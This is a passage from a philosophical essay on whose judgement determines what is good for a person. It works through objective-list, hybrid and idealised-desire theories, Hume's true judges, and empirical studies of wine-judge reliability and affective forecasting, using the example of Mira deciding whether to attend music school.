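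Mill could drop the example of the pig and still make the comparison he most needs, since people have experienced both food and conversation and can compare them as human pleasures. He could no longer cite people's refusal to become pigs as testimony, because those who refuse have tried only one of the two lives. They may still be right to refuse. A woman who became a pig would lose her friends and everything she was trying to do, and she doesn't need to know how mud feels to a pig to think that a terrible loss. Her loss is a reason for her not to become a pig, but it doesn't show that the pig is missing anything.

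Gibbs quotes a better example from Aristotle, who remarked that nobody would choose to live with a child's mind throughout his life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Adults can judge that life from experience because they have been children, though they may remember it badly and they look back on it with adult tastes. Mira's teacher, similarly, was once a beginner who would rather have been out playing than practising scales. She knows more about Mira's side of the question than Socrates knows about the pig's, though she remembers it as someone who went on to love the cello.

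## The view that human beings in general are the measure

Anyone we might ask about Mira's choice, like her teacher, has a history that could affect their answer. The general-human view is based instead on what is good for human beings in general, or what they would agree on, so no particular person's history should matter. People often rely on this view without naming it, as when they say that everybody needs friends.

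### Four claims about people in general

"Everybody needs friends" could mean that most people want friends. A survey could establish that, and we could then reasonably guess that a stranger would like company if we knew nothing else about her. But a majority's preference doesn't make something good for a person who doesn't share it, as we saw with Mill's seventy judges. Mira's teacher would also be unwise to rely on surveys, since far more people play phone games than play late Beethoven.

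The claim that friends are good for people could instead mean that friends are useful whatever else a person wants. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called the things that any rational person wants, whatever else she wants, primary goods. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. A monk and a stockbroker both need some of these. Rawls wanted to compare people's shares in a just society without ranking their aims. He didn't offer the list as a measure of how well anyone's life goes, and someone with plenty of primary goods can still be miserable.

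Or it could mean that everyone would want friends under ideal conditions. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances, and that all fully rational people would agree about this. If three ideal versions of Mira wanted different things for her, either at least one of them had reasoned badly or there was no fact about what Mira had reason to do. Smith was writing about reasons, but his idea extends easily to well-being. It doesn't require everyone to live the same way, because he allowed a person's tastes to count among her circumstances. Fully rational people could all agree that a wine lover should go to the wine bar and a beer lover to the pub. They might also agree that someone as bored by practising as Mira should stay at home.

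David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to involve imagining it as fully as possible. If "we" means all of humanity, a single person with unusual dispositions could stop friendship from being a value. Lewis also considered taking "we" to mean the speaker and people who share her dispositions, but then people with other dispositions could have other values, and judgements of value would no longer be about human beings in general.

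Finally, someone might mean that friendship fulfils human nature. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka explain what is good for people this way. For example, if acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, then knowledge is good for us.

Only the claims about what people prefer and what they would agree on make anyone's attitudes decisive. Rawls's list depends on what people want, but whether money helps a person pursue her aims doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If perfectionists are right, what fulfils human nature would fulfil it even if nobody noticed. Somebody still has to find out what that is, but her judgement would only be evidence. So someone can hold the general-human view without thinking that anybody's judgement settles what is good for Mira.

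### Why expect one standard to fit everyone

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that how much someone wants a thing doesn't determine how strong his claim is to other people's help. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If the man is hungry, his neighbours may owe him food, but they don't have the same duty to supply stone, even if he would rather have it. Scanlon thinks we seem to compare such claims by an objective standard, one that doesn't rest solely on the preferences of the people affected, but he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

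*Well-Being and Objectivity* objects that such a standard has no basis. If it is based on natural facts about health, somebody must choose which group of people to use as the norm, and that choice reflects social values. If it is based on convention, and everyone in a society agrees, the paper holds that what is most urgent is practically the same as what each person most strongly desires. But the monument builder can agree that hunger gives people a stronger claim to help and still want his monument more than food.

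The builder may even be right that building the monument is better for him than eating well. Someone who holds the own-choice view can accept this and still refuse to pay for it. Scanlon's example therefore supports a general standard for what people owe one another, not for what is good for the builder.

James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), listed what he called prudential values, which make a life good for the person living it. They include accomplishment, enjoyment, understanding, deep personal relations, and the freedom and means to choose how to live. He later argued that we can see something as good for us only if we see it as an instance of something that would be good in any normal human life. If Mira says the games are good for her because they are relaxing, she is appealing to something that would count in her teacher's life too. She would find it much harder to explain how they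 were good for her if she could say only that she wanted to play them. Griffin allowed that people differ in how much they can get from each value, so a solitary person might get less from company than most people.

Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives a similar list: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Hooker tests each by imagining two lives for the same person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of the thing in question. If the life with more achievement seems better for her, he asks whether something else could explain this, such as the pleasure that achievement brings. He thinks not, because people sometimes sacrifice pleasure and friendship to achieve something, and some never find out that they succeeded.

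The result of this test depends on who carries it out. Henry dutifully learned about insects, but most subjectivists think an otherwise similar life without that knowledge would have been no worse for him. Hooker could reply that only important knowledge counts. He follows Hurka in ranking broad, explanatory knowledge above narrow facts, such as middling players' batting averages in one month thirty-three years ago. But if Henry had mastered evolutionary biology and still didn't care about it, Hooker and the subjectivists would presumably disagree about him again.

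Where the two-lives test gives no clear answer, Hooker asks whether we feel sympathy for a person who lacks the supposed good. We feel sorry for people without friends, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives. He tentatively concludes that living morally is not a distinct part of well-being, although it is a significant achievement. He recognises that we might withhold sympathy because we think bad people deserve to do badly. The sympathy test can also lead us to count something as a good when it isn't, since we may feel sorry for someone merely because we imagine how we would feel in her place.

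Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, won't use such intuitions to choose between theories. He suspects that each philosopher who writes a list is insisting on preferences that come from their own history and culture. He thinks published lists overlap partly because most of the philosophers writing in English about well-being have similar backgrounds, and he expects that a Zen monk would emphasise non-attachment instead. People with similar educations aren't independent witnesses, but the monk example would be a stronger objection to the lists if the monk denied that friendship and knowledge are good for him. He might accept that they are and still rank non-attachment above them.

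Martha Nussbaum tried to draw up a list that people from very different cultures could accept. *Women and Human Development* (2000), which draws on her work with women in India, lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, the use of the senses, imagination and thought, affiliation with other people, and play. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. A fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. A government can therefore secure capabilities without making anyone use them. Nussbaum did not rely on people's preferences, partly because poor women may have learned to want very little. She proposed her list as a minimum that every society owes its members, not as a complete account of how well their lives go.

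### People who don't fit

Rawls's grass-counter is a talented mathematician who supports himself by solving difficult problems for a fee but enjoys only counting blades of grass. He has the income and liberty he needs for it, so he isn't short of primary goods. Hooker thinks satisfying a desire like his is no benefit in itself, but the pleasure he takes in counting is a benefit, because innocent pleasure is on Hooker's list whatever its source. So a contented grass-counter can be doing fairly well in one respect.

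He might still be missing a lot. Hooker argues that the more a life contains of one good, the less it gains from more of it. Someone with many achievements and no friends would gain much more from a first friend than from another achievement. By that reasoning, a friend would do the grass-counter more good than another difficult theorem. But he takes no pleasure in company, and it is doubtful whether anyone can have a friend whose company he never enjoys. Hooker could say that the man is unlucky, like someone who can't see the colours in a great painting. That may be true, but it gives the man no reason to stop counting grass if he can't enjoy anything else.

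Some people don't fit a general list of human goods because their capacities differ from the human norm. A woman who was born deaf can't hear music, so if music were on the list, she would lack one of the goods of human life. If the entry were instead the appreciation of beauty, she could find it in painting or sign-language poetry. The entries therefore need to be broad. A harder case is a man with a severe intellectual disability who loves his family and enjoys swimming but will never have much of what Hooker calls important knowledge. If human nature consists mainly in the exercise of reason, as Aristotle thought, perfectionism implies that this man lacks the chief human good.

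The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Aristotle's argument seems to confuse being a good example of a human being with having what is good for a human being. Someone might be untypical without being any worse off for it. Suppose a drug doubled the memory of everybody except a few people who couldn't take it. Those few would now fall below the norm. Some might lose their jobs or struggle to follow conversations, which would be bad for them, but anyone whose life went on as before would have lost nothing. A perfectionist who replies that human nature isn't a matter of averages needs another way to identify it, and can't choose the capacities that make a life go well without first deciding what is good for people.

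Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, asks less of people than Aristotle did. She defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life, and holds that a worthwhile life requires two traits. The first is autonomy, which she understands as a disposition to think for oneself about important matters. The second is a disposition to seek the truth about those matters and live accordingly. Neither trait requires brilliance or high culture, though critics call objective theories elitist. Badhwar admits that some people acquire these traits more easily than others, but points out that some people are also born with sunnier temperaments, and that this would be a poor reason to leave happiness out of well-being.

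However, she says that everyone capable of well-being has the ability to develop these traits. The man who enjoys swimming may lack that ability, in which case he isn't capable of well-being. Since she uses "well-being" for a person's highest good, she can still agree that he is better off happy than miserable. But most people who knew him would go further and say that his life was going well.

Some philosophers have proposed separate theories of well-being for different groups, such as adults and children, or able-bodied people and people with disabilities. That would free the man from an unsuitable standard, but give up the idea that one standard fits all human beings. Nussbaum prefers to keep one list for everyone because she fears that if people with severe mental disabilities had a shorter list, societies would find it too easy to stop trying to help them. This is a good reason for governments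 to use a single list, but it doesn't show that everyone who lacks something on it is worse off for lacking it.

### Goods that a person must endorse

Ronald Dworkin held that nothing can make a person's life better if she thinks it has no value. On his view, friendship might be good for people in general and still not improve the life of a hermit who sincerely rejects it. He required the endorsement to be genuine, so parents can't make piano lessons good for a child by frightening her into approving of them. His condition depends on a person's actual convictions, so it is stricter than the resonance requirement, which can be met if something would attract her once she was rational and informed.

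Badhwar accepts a similar condition. She thinks meaningful relationships and great art are valuable in a human life whether or not a given person likes them, but become part of that person's well-being only if he enjoys them, finds them fulfilling or has some other favourable attitude towards them. (Bad values are different, in her view, because they deprive a person of well-being even if he approves of them.) Forcing good pursuits on someone who resists them therefore doesn't improve his well-being. Critics fear that objective theories would justify coercion, and this condition removes the main reason for it.

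Hooker rejects such conditions. He imagines a woman who for years resents a relationship she did not choose, then realises that it is one of the most significant things in her life. She might well think that she had been better off all along than she knew. Hooker argues that if this is true, it would have been true even if she had died without realising it. Her resentment still counts as a loss, and might outweigh the gain. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because it is hard to imagine a rewarding relationship that someone resents in every respect. If she laughed at the other person's jokes and felt safe in their company, she had favourable attitudes towards parts of it. Badhwar could agree that those parts were good for her, though Dworkin couldn't if the woman was convinced that they were worthless.

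For Wall and Sobel, a theory is subjective only if it gives a role to warrantless attitudes, meaning favourable attitudes that the value of the thing doesn't call for. A preference for one good whisky over another is usually such an attitude. Neither whisky's quality calls for the preference, but the one a person likes more is better for her. A theory on which people benefit only from enjoying what is truly excellent can't explain this.

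The two philosophers combine this idea with objective goods in a hybrid theory. They see no reason to limit the idea to tastes and smells. If liking the taste of a whisky can make it good for someone, wanting to count grass can make counting good for him too, provided he has an accurate idea of what he wants and the desire doesn't conflict with objective goods. They argue that a friend concerned for the grass-counter's own sake would care whether he counted eagerly or with complete indifference, even if he counted the same number of blades either way.

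They also think that some objective goods benefit people who don't want them. They argue that anyone who believes in objective goods must accept that something a person values less can be better for her than something she values more. That already separates her good from her attitudes, so it would be odd to insist that something she doesn't value at all can never benefit her. Their example is playing the violin, which can train a person's ear and develop her talents even if she doesn't enjoy it. They think that when parents make a child do something she doesn't love, it is better for her if the activity is valuable than if it is worthless, even if she never comes to appreciate it.

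This comparison seems right, but it is easier than most real choices because the child loves neither activity. Parents can't learn from it how much enjoyment they should sacrifice to improve a child's ear. The hybrid theory sets limits for a life as a whole. Severe enough suffering can ruin a life full of achievement, and a completely pointless or debased life isn't good for the person living it, however much she enjoys it. Between these limits, somebody still has to weigh the goods against each other. The theory's defenders also assume that there are objective goods without trying to prove it, so the theory won't persuade a committed subjectivist.

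### General advice without general goods

Shogenji rejects objective goods but thinks almost everyone should value some of the same things. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is then aware of match those she then values. Because people's values change with their circumstances, choosing how to live can also mean choosing what to value.

Shogenji writes W(x | y) for how well a person's life would go in conditions x, judged by the values she would have in conditions y. Suppose that after years as a cellist, Mira would rate her own life 8 out of 10 and a life of games 3, while after years of games, she would rate her own life 6 and a cellist's life 2. Either way, she would prefer the life she had lived. Shogenji ignores the 3 and the 2 because each rates one life by the values of another. He compares W(music | music), which is 8, with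 W(games | games), which is 6, and concludes that music would be better for her. He calls a person's values defective if she would regret attaining what she values, meaning that some alternative would score higher when judged by the values she would have there.

Shogenji's example is a choice between being a modestly successful musician and living a life of "indolence and indulgence". He supposes that the musician comes to value her work more, partly because she is surrounded by people who share her interest in it. The idle person gets bored and eventually runs out of new passive pleasures she can afford. She may still dislike the thought of a musician's discipline, but she can imagine how she would feel about it if she had become a musician.

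This leads to some nearly universal advice. People need relevant knowledge and good health to sustain almost any kind of life, just as Rawls's primary goods are useful for almost any plan. Since people have to learn and look after themselves anyway, Shogenji thinks they will do better if they come to enjoy it. He doesn't need to claim that knowledge or health is good for someone regardless of what she values.

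But the comparison works only if the cellist's 8 and the games player's 6 are on the same scale, and they may not be, because the two people have different values. Shogenji accepts that many comparisons have no answer. For example, someone might regret neither being a musician nor being a philosopher, although neither life is better and they aren't equally good. The idle life is worse in his example because he supposes that it becomes boring. If someone could stay contentedly idle, and would have been less satisfied as a musician, Shogenji's theory would imply that the idle life was better for them.

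### Mira's choice

Mira needs health, some money and the freedom to change her mind whatever else she wants, which isn't true of music school or phone games. A course at the school might prepare her for little besides music, but if she turns down the place, she may never get another chance to study music seriously.

Griffin and Hooker give her teacher a better argument. Playing late Beethoven well is a difficult achievement and requires a kind of understanding that tile-matching games don't. The games offer pleasure, which is also on both lists, and Nussbaum's list includes play. None of these lists assigns weights to its items, but Hooker's point about diminishing returns is some help. After twelve years of lessons, Mira has already achieved a lot, so further progress might add less to her life than it would to a beginner's. If she would lose most of her friends by practising for five hours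 a day, she might be better off at home even by Hooker's list. But if she would have just as many friends at the school, and would never attempt anything difficult again if she stayed at home, she would be better off going by the same list.

Mira's teacher could also ask her whether she thinks the twelve years were wasted. On the hybrid theory, they probably did her some good even though she never came to love the cello. Dworkin would agree only if she thought they had some value. She might well think so and still feel that twelve years were enough.

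## What makes one judge better than another

If Hooker and the subjectivists disagree about whether evolutionary biology did Henry any good, repeating the two-lives test won't settle it, because both sides have already done it. We would need to know which of them judges lives better. The other views also require a way to rank judges. On the informed-self view, the better judge is the person who knows more, and on the experienced-judge view, it is someone who can enjoy both of the things being compared. Even on the own-choice view, we have to decide which of a patient's choices counts when her choices change with her doctor's wording.

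Suppose Mira asks why her teacher's opinion of the two lives should count for more than hers. If the reason is that the teacher is usually right about such things, then one of the lives was already better for Mira before the teacher had an opinion, and the teacher's verdict is only evidence of which one. If the reason is that the teacher is calm and has wide experience, Mira can ask why those qualities matter. If they matter because they help people get the answer right, the verdict is again only evidence. If they matter for some other reason, we need to know what it is, because it isn't obvious why being calm would give anyone the power to make something good for Mira.

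People who use judges only as evidence can accept all of this. It is a serious problem for constitutive views, whose defenders have to prefer some judges to others without relying on the judges' record of being right.

### Hume's true judges

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume tried to rank critics of art while holding that beauty depends on feeling. He begins with the argument against ranking them. Of a thousand different opinions on a subject, only one is right, because opinions refer to something beyond themselves. Feelings don't, so a thousand different feelings about a poem could all be right. Hume thinks people accept this argument only when the poems being compared are nearly equal. Anyone who said that John Ogilby, a minor poet, was as good as Milton would sound as absurd as someone who said that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

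Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what some critics have and others lack. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a cask. Both say it is good, except that one tastes a little leather and the other a little iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume uses the word "delicacy" for their ability to notice small or mixed qualities. He adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though the people who laughed would have been harder to convince.

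Delicacy is one of Hume's five marks of a true judge. A critic also needs practice, because a first reading is hurried and confused. She needs comparison, because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them too much. She must be free from prejudice, which means setting aside any friendship with the author and taking the point of view of his intended audience. She also needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and to judge whether it achieves its purpose. Hume thinks that few people have all five and that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste.

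Critics have often accused Hume of arguing in a circle, because he says good poems are those that true judges approve of, and true judges seem to be people who approve of good poems. Hume invites the charge by saying that the best test of someone's delicacy is to appeal to models that many nations and ages have admired. But he also says that questions about who is a true judge and who is a pretender are "questions of fact, not of sentiment". We can find out whether a critic has read widely, whether she owes the author money and whether she notices things that other readers miss, all without deciding which poems are good. Appealing to the models need not be circular either, because a historian can establish that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, without ranking any poems.

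This is a good account of how to recognise the judges, but it doesn't explain why their preferences have authority. The key shows that the kinsmen really did taste iron and leather, but not that iron makes wine worse. A third taster might have noticed the iron just as clearly and liked it, and nothing in the cask would have proved him wrong. Similarly, we could test whether Mira's teacher hears a change of key that Mira misses, and still not know whether Mira would be better off spending her evenings listening for such things.

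Hume's explanation is that human minds are built alike. Some qualities naturally please us, and when they don't, the cause is usually a defect in us, like the fever in Aristotle's example. True judges therefore feel what the rest of us would feel if nothing interfered. But Hume makes an exception for differences of temperament, age and country, for which nobody is to blame. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume says it would be pointless to look for a standard to correct him. We choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because their disposition is like ours. If Mira's liking for quiet evenings and undemanding games is a difference of this kind, Hume's judges have no authority over it.

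Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares these critics to judges in certain common-law traditions. A common-law judge has to follow earlier decisions but also adds to them, so her verdict can be partly a finding and partly a ruling. A standard can likewise depend partly on the judges without being simply whatever they say. But a court can make rulings because a legal system gives it that power, and nobody has appointed a court to rule on what is good for Mira.

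### Why anyone else should care

Jerrold Levinson, in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), grants that true judges exist and that we can recognise them, but asks why a person who isn't one should care what they like. If she enjoys the books she has, it isn't clear why she should exchange them for books that please a different sort of person.

His answer starts with masterpieces, works that have pleased many kinds of people over a long time and so evidently have a great capacity to give rewarding experiences. Someone who can fully appreciate them is good at detecting that capacity, so when she recommends a less famous book, other people have reason to expect that it would reward them too. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* adopts Levinson's view that we want a standard of taste to predict which works will give us the most pleasure. On this account,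 critics have authority because their judgements are evidence of what will please us, and that authority depends on how well they predict the pleasure of people unlike themselves.

Trained tasters' judgements may not predict very well what untrained people will enjoy. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg, Dreber and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 6,000 tastings in which people rated wines without knowing the price. On average, people without training in wine enjoyed the more expensive bottles slightly less than the cheaper ones. People with training showed no such tendency, and may have enjoyed the expensive bottles more. So an untrained person buying wine for herself shouldn't assume she will like what a trained taster likes. The taster might reply that she would come to like it if she trained too, but training takes time and money, and it might spoil her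 pleasure in cheap wine. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and his friends, but he thinks a delicate taste in wit or beauty is different because it is the source of our finest enjoyments.

Levinson's answer is also hard to extend from books to lives, because it isn't clear what would take the place of the masterpieces. The lives that people have admired for longest include those of saints, heroes and philosophers, but many of the saints died horribly, and Athens put Socrates to death. These lives have lasted as examples of admirable conduct, and being able to appreciate them doesn't show that someone can recognise a life that is good for the person living it.

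Levinson later raised a problem for people who try to become ideal critics. If they all succeeded, they might all like the same things, and most of us would be sorry to lose a taste that is distinctively our own. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail, but that the problem may not be genuine. Hume's remarks about temperament suggest one reason to doubt that it is genuine, since two perfect critics with different temperaments could still differ over Ovid and Tacitus.

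### Enoch's watch

Levinson can treat judges' verdicts as evidence of a book's capacity to reward readers, because he thinks that capacity doesn't depend on the verdicts. Defenders of the informed-self view can't treat informed desires as mere evidence of what is good, because they think those desires make things good. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what reason these defenders could have for preferring informed desires to the ones people actually have.

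He compares giving a person more information before consulting her desires to repairing a watch. Checking the battery and cleaning the mechanism make sense because the time doesn't depend on your watch, and a better watch will track it more reliably. If your watch made it whatever time it showed, it would be right even with a flat battery, and you would have no reason of this kind to repair it. Similarly, giving a person more information makes obvious sense if there is an independent truth about her good for her desires to track. People who think that her desires create that truth can't use this explanation.

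Enoch then considers two other replies they could give. They could say that informed desires give more plausible results, since a theory based on actual desires has trouble with cases like the man who is allergic to cherries. Enoch answers that one could construct many theories with plausible results, and that a good theory needs something more in its favour. Or they could follow David Lewis and appeal to what people ordinarily do. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch agrees, but he thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value and that imagination helps us find it.

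Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat a theory that treats ordinary thinking about value as confused and offers informed desire as a replacement for it, without claiming to describe what people mean now. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Railton, Brandt and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly this way.

Sobel also thinks that subjectivists have a better reason to idealise, which Enoch overlooked. In his example, to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time and vary the order. We could do this without any opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions do help her to track an independent truth, but only about what each flavour is like. For Sobel, information about the music school does the same for Mira. As with the woman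 and her high school sweetheart, it makes her desire a response to what the school is really like, and that desire can still be what makes the school good for her. He also doubts that anyone chose full information to rig the results, since critics of the theory complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because their concern about alienation is about the person as she is now. Sobel replies that this would give authority to every desire she has, including those she is alienated from. An addict who hates his craving would hardly feel respected by a theory that gave it full weight, whereas most people don't feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more.

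In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch responds to Sobel and returns to the complaint that theories of this kind rarely let all of our actual responses count. Sobel's account does seem to leave part of that complaint unanswered. It explains well why a desire should lose its authority if it rests on a false picture of its object, but less well why a desire that nobody has should gain authority. Someone who has never thought about pineapple has no mistaken desire for it to correct. Sobel could say that she is already disposed to love pineapple and tasting it only brings this out. But then he is relying on something about her as she actually is, as Enoch thought a subjectivist should.

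The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjective theory. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Mira's case can illustrate two such roles. Suppose she says on Monday that she wants to go to the school and on Tuesday that she doesn't. Asking what she would say after a good night's sleep, with both answers in front of her, might help to establish what she already cares about. If we ask instead what she would want after four imagined years at the school, we might give her something new to care about. The first question is easier to justify, because subjectivists have to know what Mira's attitudes are before they can say that those attitudes make anything good for her.

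### Choosing a procedure

A taster can rinse toothpaste out of her mouth because everyone agrees that it isn't part of the ice cream. It is harder to decide whether to discount Mira's fear of auditions. The fear might be distorting her view of the school, or it might be part of what she is like, and so part of what the school would be like for her.

Conditions on a good judge can be procedural or substantive. Procedural conditions concern how she reaches her verdict, for example that she has the facts, reasons without error and takes her time. Substantive conditions concern what she values or concludes, for example that she is benevolent or takes no pleasure in cruelty. Procedural conditions alone may admit a judge who knows everything, reasons perfectly and still wants other people to suffer. Substantive conditions can exclude her, but if we admit only people who dislike cruelty, for example,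 we learn nothing from their agreement that cruelty is bad.

Hume sets both procedural and moral conditions for good critics. He tells them to adopt the point of view of a work's original audience, but he refuses to do so himself when ancient poets describe vicious conduct without condemning it. He thinks anyone confident in his own moral standard is right not to bend it for any writer. Some conditions are hard to classify. "Free from prejudice" sounds procedural, but somebody has to decide which attitudes are prejudices. Even calmness isn't neutral, since a person deciding whether to marry may see some things more clearly when she is calm and others when she is in love.

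The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has been drawn to the idea that our values are those of an idealised self, argues that choosing a procedure for idealising someone is already a value judgement. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether her true values are selfish then depends on whether her idealised self has read the novel. She would call the change brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. She could know every fact about the novel and its effects and still not know which description to accept.

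A person's present attitudes may not settle which procedure she should use to reflect, because she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to want. Even if she isn't torn, letting those attitudes decide would make her opinions about procedure the only ones she couldn't be wrong about. Letting her idealised self decide would be circular, because we need to choose a procedure before we can say what her idealised self would think. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because a thoroughly brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing.

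Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. Many possible versions of a person may agree about a good deal, and if almost all of them reject something, she has a reason to avoid it. Where they disagree, he thinks she must decide which to listen to, and that in deciding she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. The reason for preferring one judge to another then comes from what the person choosing the judge cares about, so it matters who chooses. If Mira's teacher insists that nobody can know what Mira really wants until she has spent four years at the school, the teacher has built some of her own love of music into the procedure.

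### Whether qualified judges agree

If qualified judges nearly always agreed, it would matter less how we chose them. Most of the evidence on whether they agree comes from people with only some of the relevant qualifications, and much of it concerns judgements about things other than people's lives.

In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers report a 2020 survey on a hundred philosophical questions. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 took part, and only some of those answered the question about theories of well-being. About 53 percent accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory and about 19 percent towards a desire theory, while hedonism was less popular than either. A majority of this size is weak evidence for a theory, especially as many respondents specialise in other subjects and share much of their training.

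The survey also asked what well-being is, not whose life is going well. Hume noticed that people who argue about art tend to agree in general terms, since everyone praises elegance, but disagree about particular poems. He thought scientists disagree more about general principles than about particular cases. Philosophers who study well-being are more like the scientists. A hedonist and an objective list theorist will both say that a man who is ill, lonely and in constant pain is doing badly, but they will give different explanations.

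In *What Makes a Life Good?* (1998), Laura King and Christie Napa studied the judgements of people without philosophical training. They showed 104 students and 264 other adults a questionnaire that someone had supposedly filled in about their job. They varied how much happiness, meaning and money the person seemed to have, and asked participants how desirable and how morally good that person's life was. Happiness and meaning raised both ratings, and money mattered relatively little. This suggests that people broadly agree about what makes a life desirable, but averages can hide a minority who would rather have the money. Participants also rated happier lives as morally better, so they may not have been separating well-being from other ways in which a life can be good.

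How a question is worded can also affect the answers. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and expected readers to refuse to plug in. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent did. Some people who would refuse to plug in may therefore be attached to the life they know rather than to reality itself.

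Wine competitions can test how consistent experienced judges are by serving them the same wine more than once without telling them. Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, did this at the California State Fair over four years. He gave panels of judges three samples from the same bottle among their other wines. Only about one judge in ten scored all three within the same medal category. Another one in ten sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked.

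Hume relied on a joint verdict, and averaging helps if judges make independent errors. If each judge's score is typically off by four points, the average of sixteen judges will typically be off by only one. But averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that all the judges share, and a small panel may not remove much of the random error either. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), Hodgson followed 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions. Of these, 47 percent won a gold medal somewhere, but 84 percent of the gold medallists won nothing in at least one other competition.

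These results don't transfer directly to judgements about lives. A wine judge tastes dozens of similar wines in a day, whereas Mira's teacher has had years to think about music and about Mira. But the teacher's judgement is harder to check, because nobody can show her the same life three times without her recognising it and see whether her answer changes. If judges of lives, like judges of wine, are more consistent about what they dislike, we should trust them more when they warn us against a life than when they rank two that might both be good. The teacher would probably be right that a friendless life in constant pain would be bad for Mira. We have less reason to believe her when she says that four years at the school would be better for Mira than four contented years at home.

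## Evidence on who best predicts what a person will enjoy or want

Researchers can check small predictions about how someone will feel, though nobody can check the teacher's verdict on four years of Mira's life. They ask a person how she will feel about a date or an exam result, then compare her answer with what she reports afterwards. These studies can help show who knows what is good for her, but not what makes it good. They measure only enjoyment or preference, so they are evidence about her good only to the extent that it depends on those.

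### Predicting one's own feelings

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert use the term "affective forecasting" for predicting one's own future feelings. In many studies by them and others, people expected events to affect them more than the events did, an error known as the impact bias. Football fans overestimated how much a result would change their mood, and academics overestimated the effect of winning or losing tenure. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main causes. One is focalism, thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Someone imagining a lottery win thinks of the freedom and forgets the tax and the relatives asking for money. The other is immune neglect, underestimating how well one will cope.

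In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that the format of the questions had inflated the errors in people's predictions of their feelings. In a typical study, people imagine that their candidate has won an election and then predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the election, they report how happy they feel in general, without any mention of the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that people took the first question to be about their feelings about the election and the second to be about their lives as a whole.

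They tested this on 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The two groups' predictions were almost identical. A few days after he won, students who reported their general happiness gave much less extreme ratings than they had predicted. But among students who reported their feelings about the result, Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, and McCain's were about as unhappy as they had predicted. In a separate study of 200 students, at least three quarters of those who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election.

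A study of 181 students taking an exam found similar results. Most got a lower grade than they expected. Of these, the students asked in the usual format had predicted a general happiness of 4.4 out of 9 after a disappointing grade, but they reported 6.4. Others first answered two extra questions, which made it clear that the general question was about their overall mood. They predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so their error was about two thirds smaller. When students predicted how they would feel about the grade itself, they were right on average. Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, when they reported their general feelings some time after the event. When they reported their feelings about the event, the average error was much smaller and not statistically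 distinguishable from zero.

This convincingly corrects the claim that people don't know their own feelings, but an accurate average can hide large individual errors. In the exam study, the feelings individual students predicted about their grade had a correlation of only 0.31 with the feelings they reported, where 1 would be a perfect match. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a fail. In the election study the correlation was 0.89, but partly because Obama's supporters were pleased and McCain's weren't, which was easy to predict.

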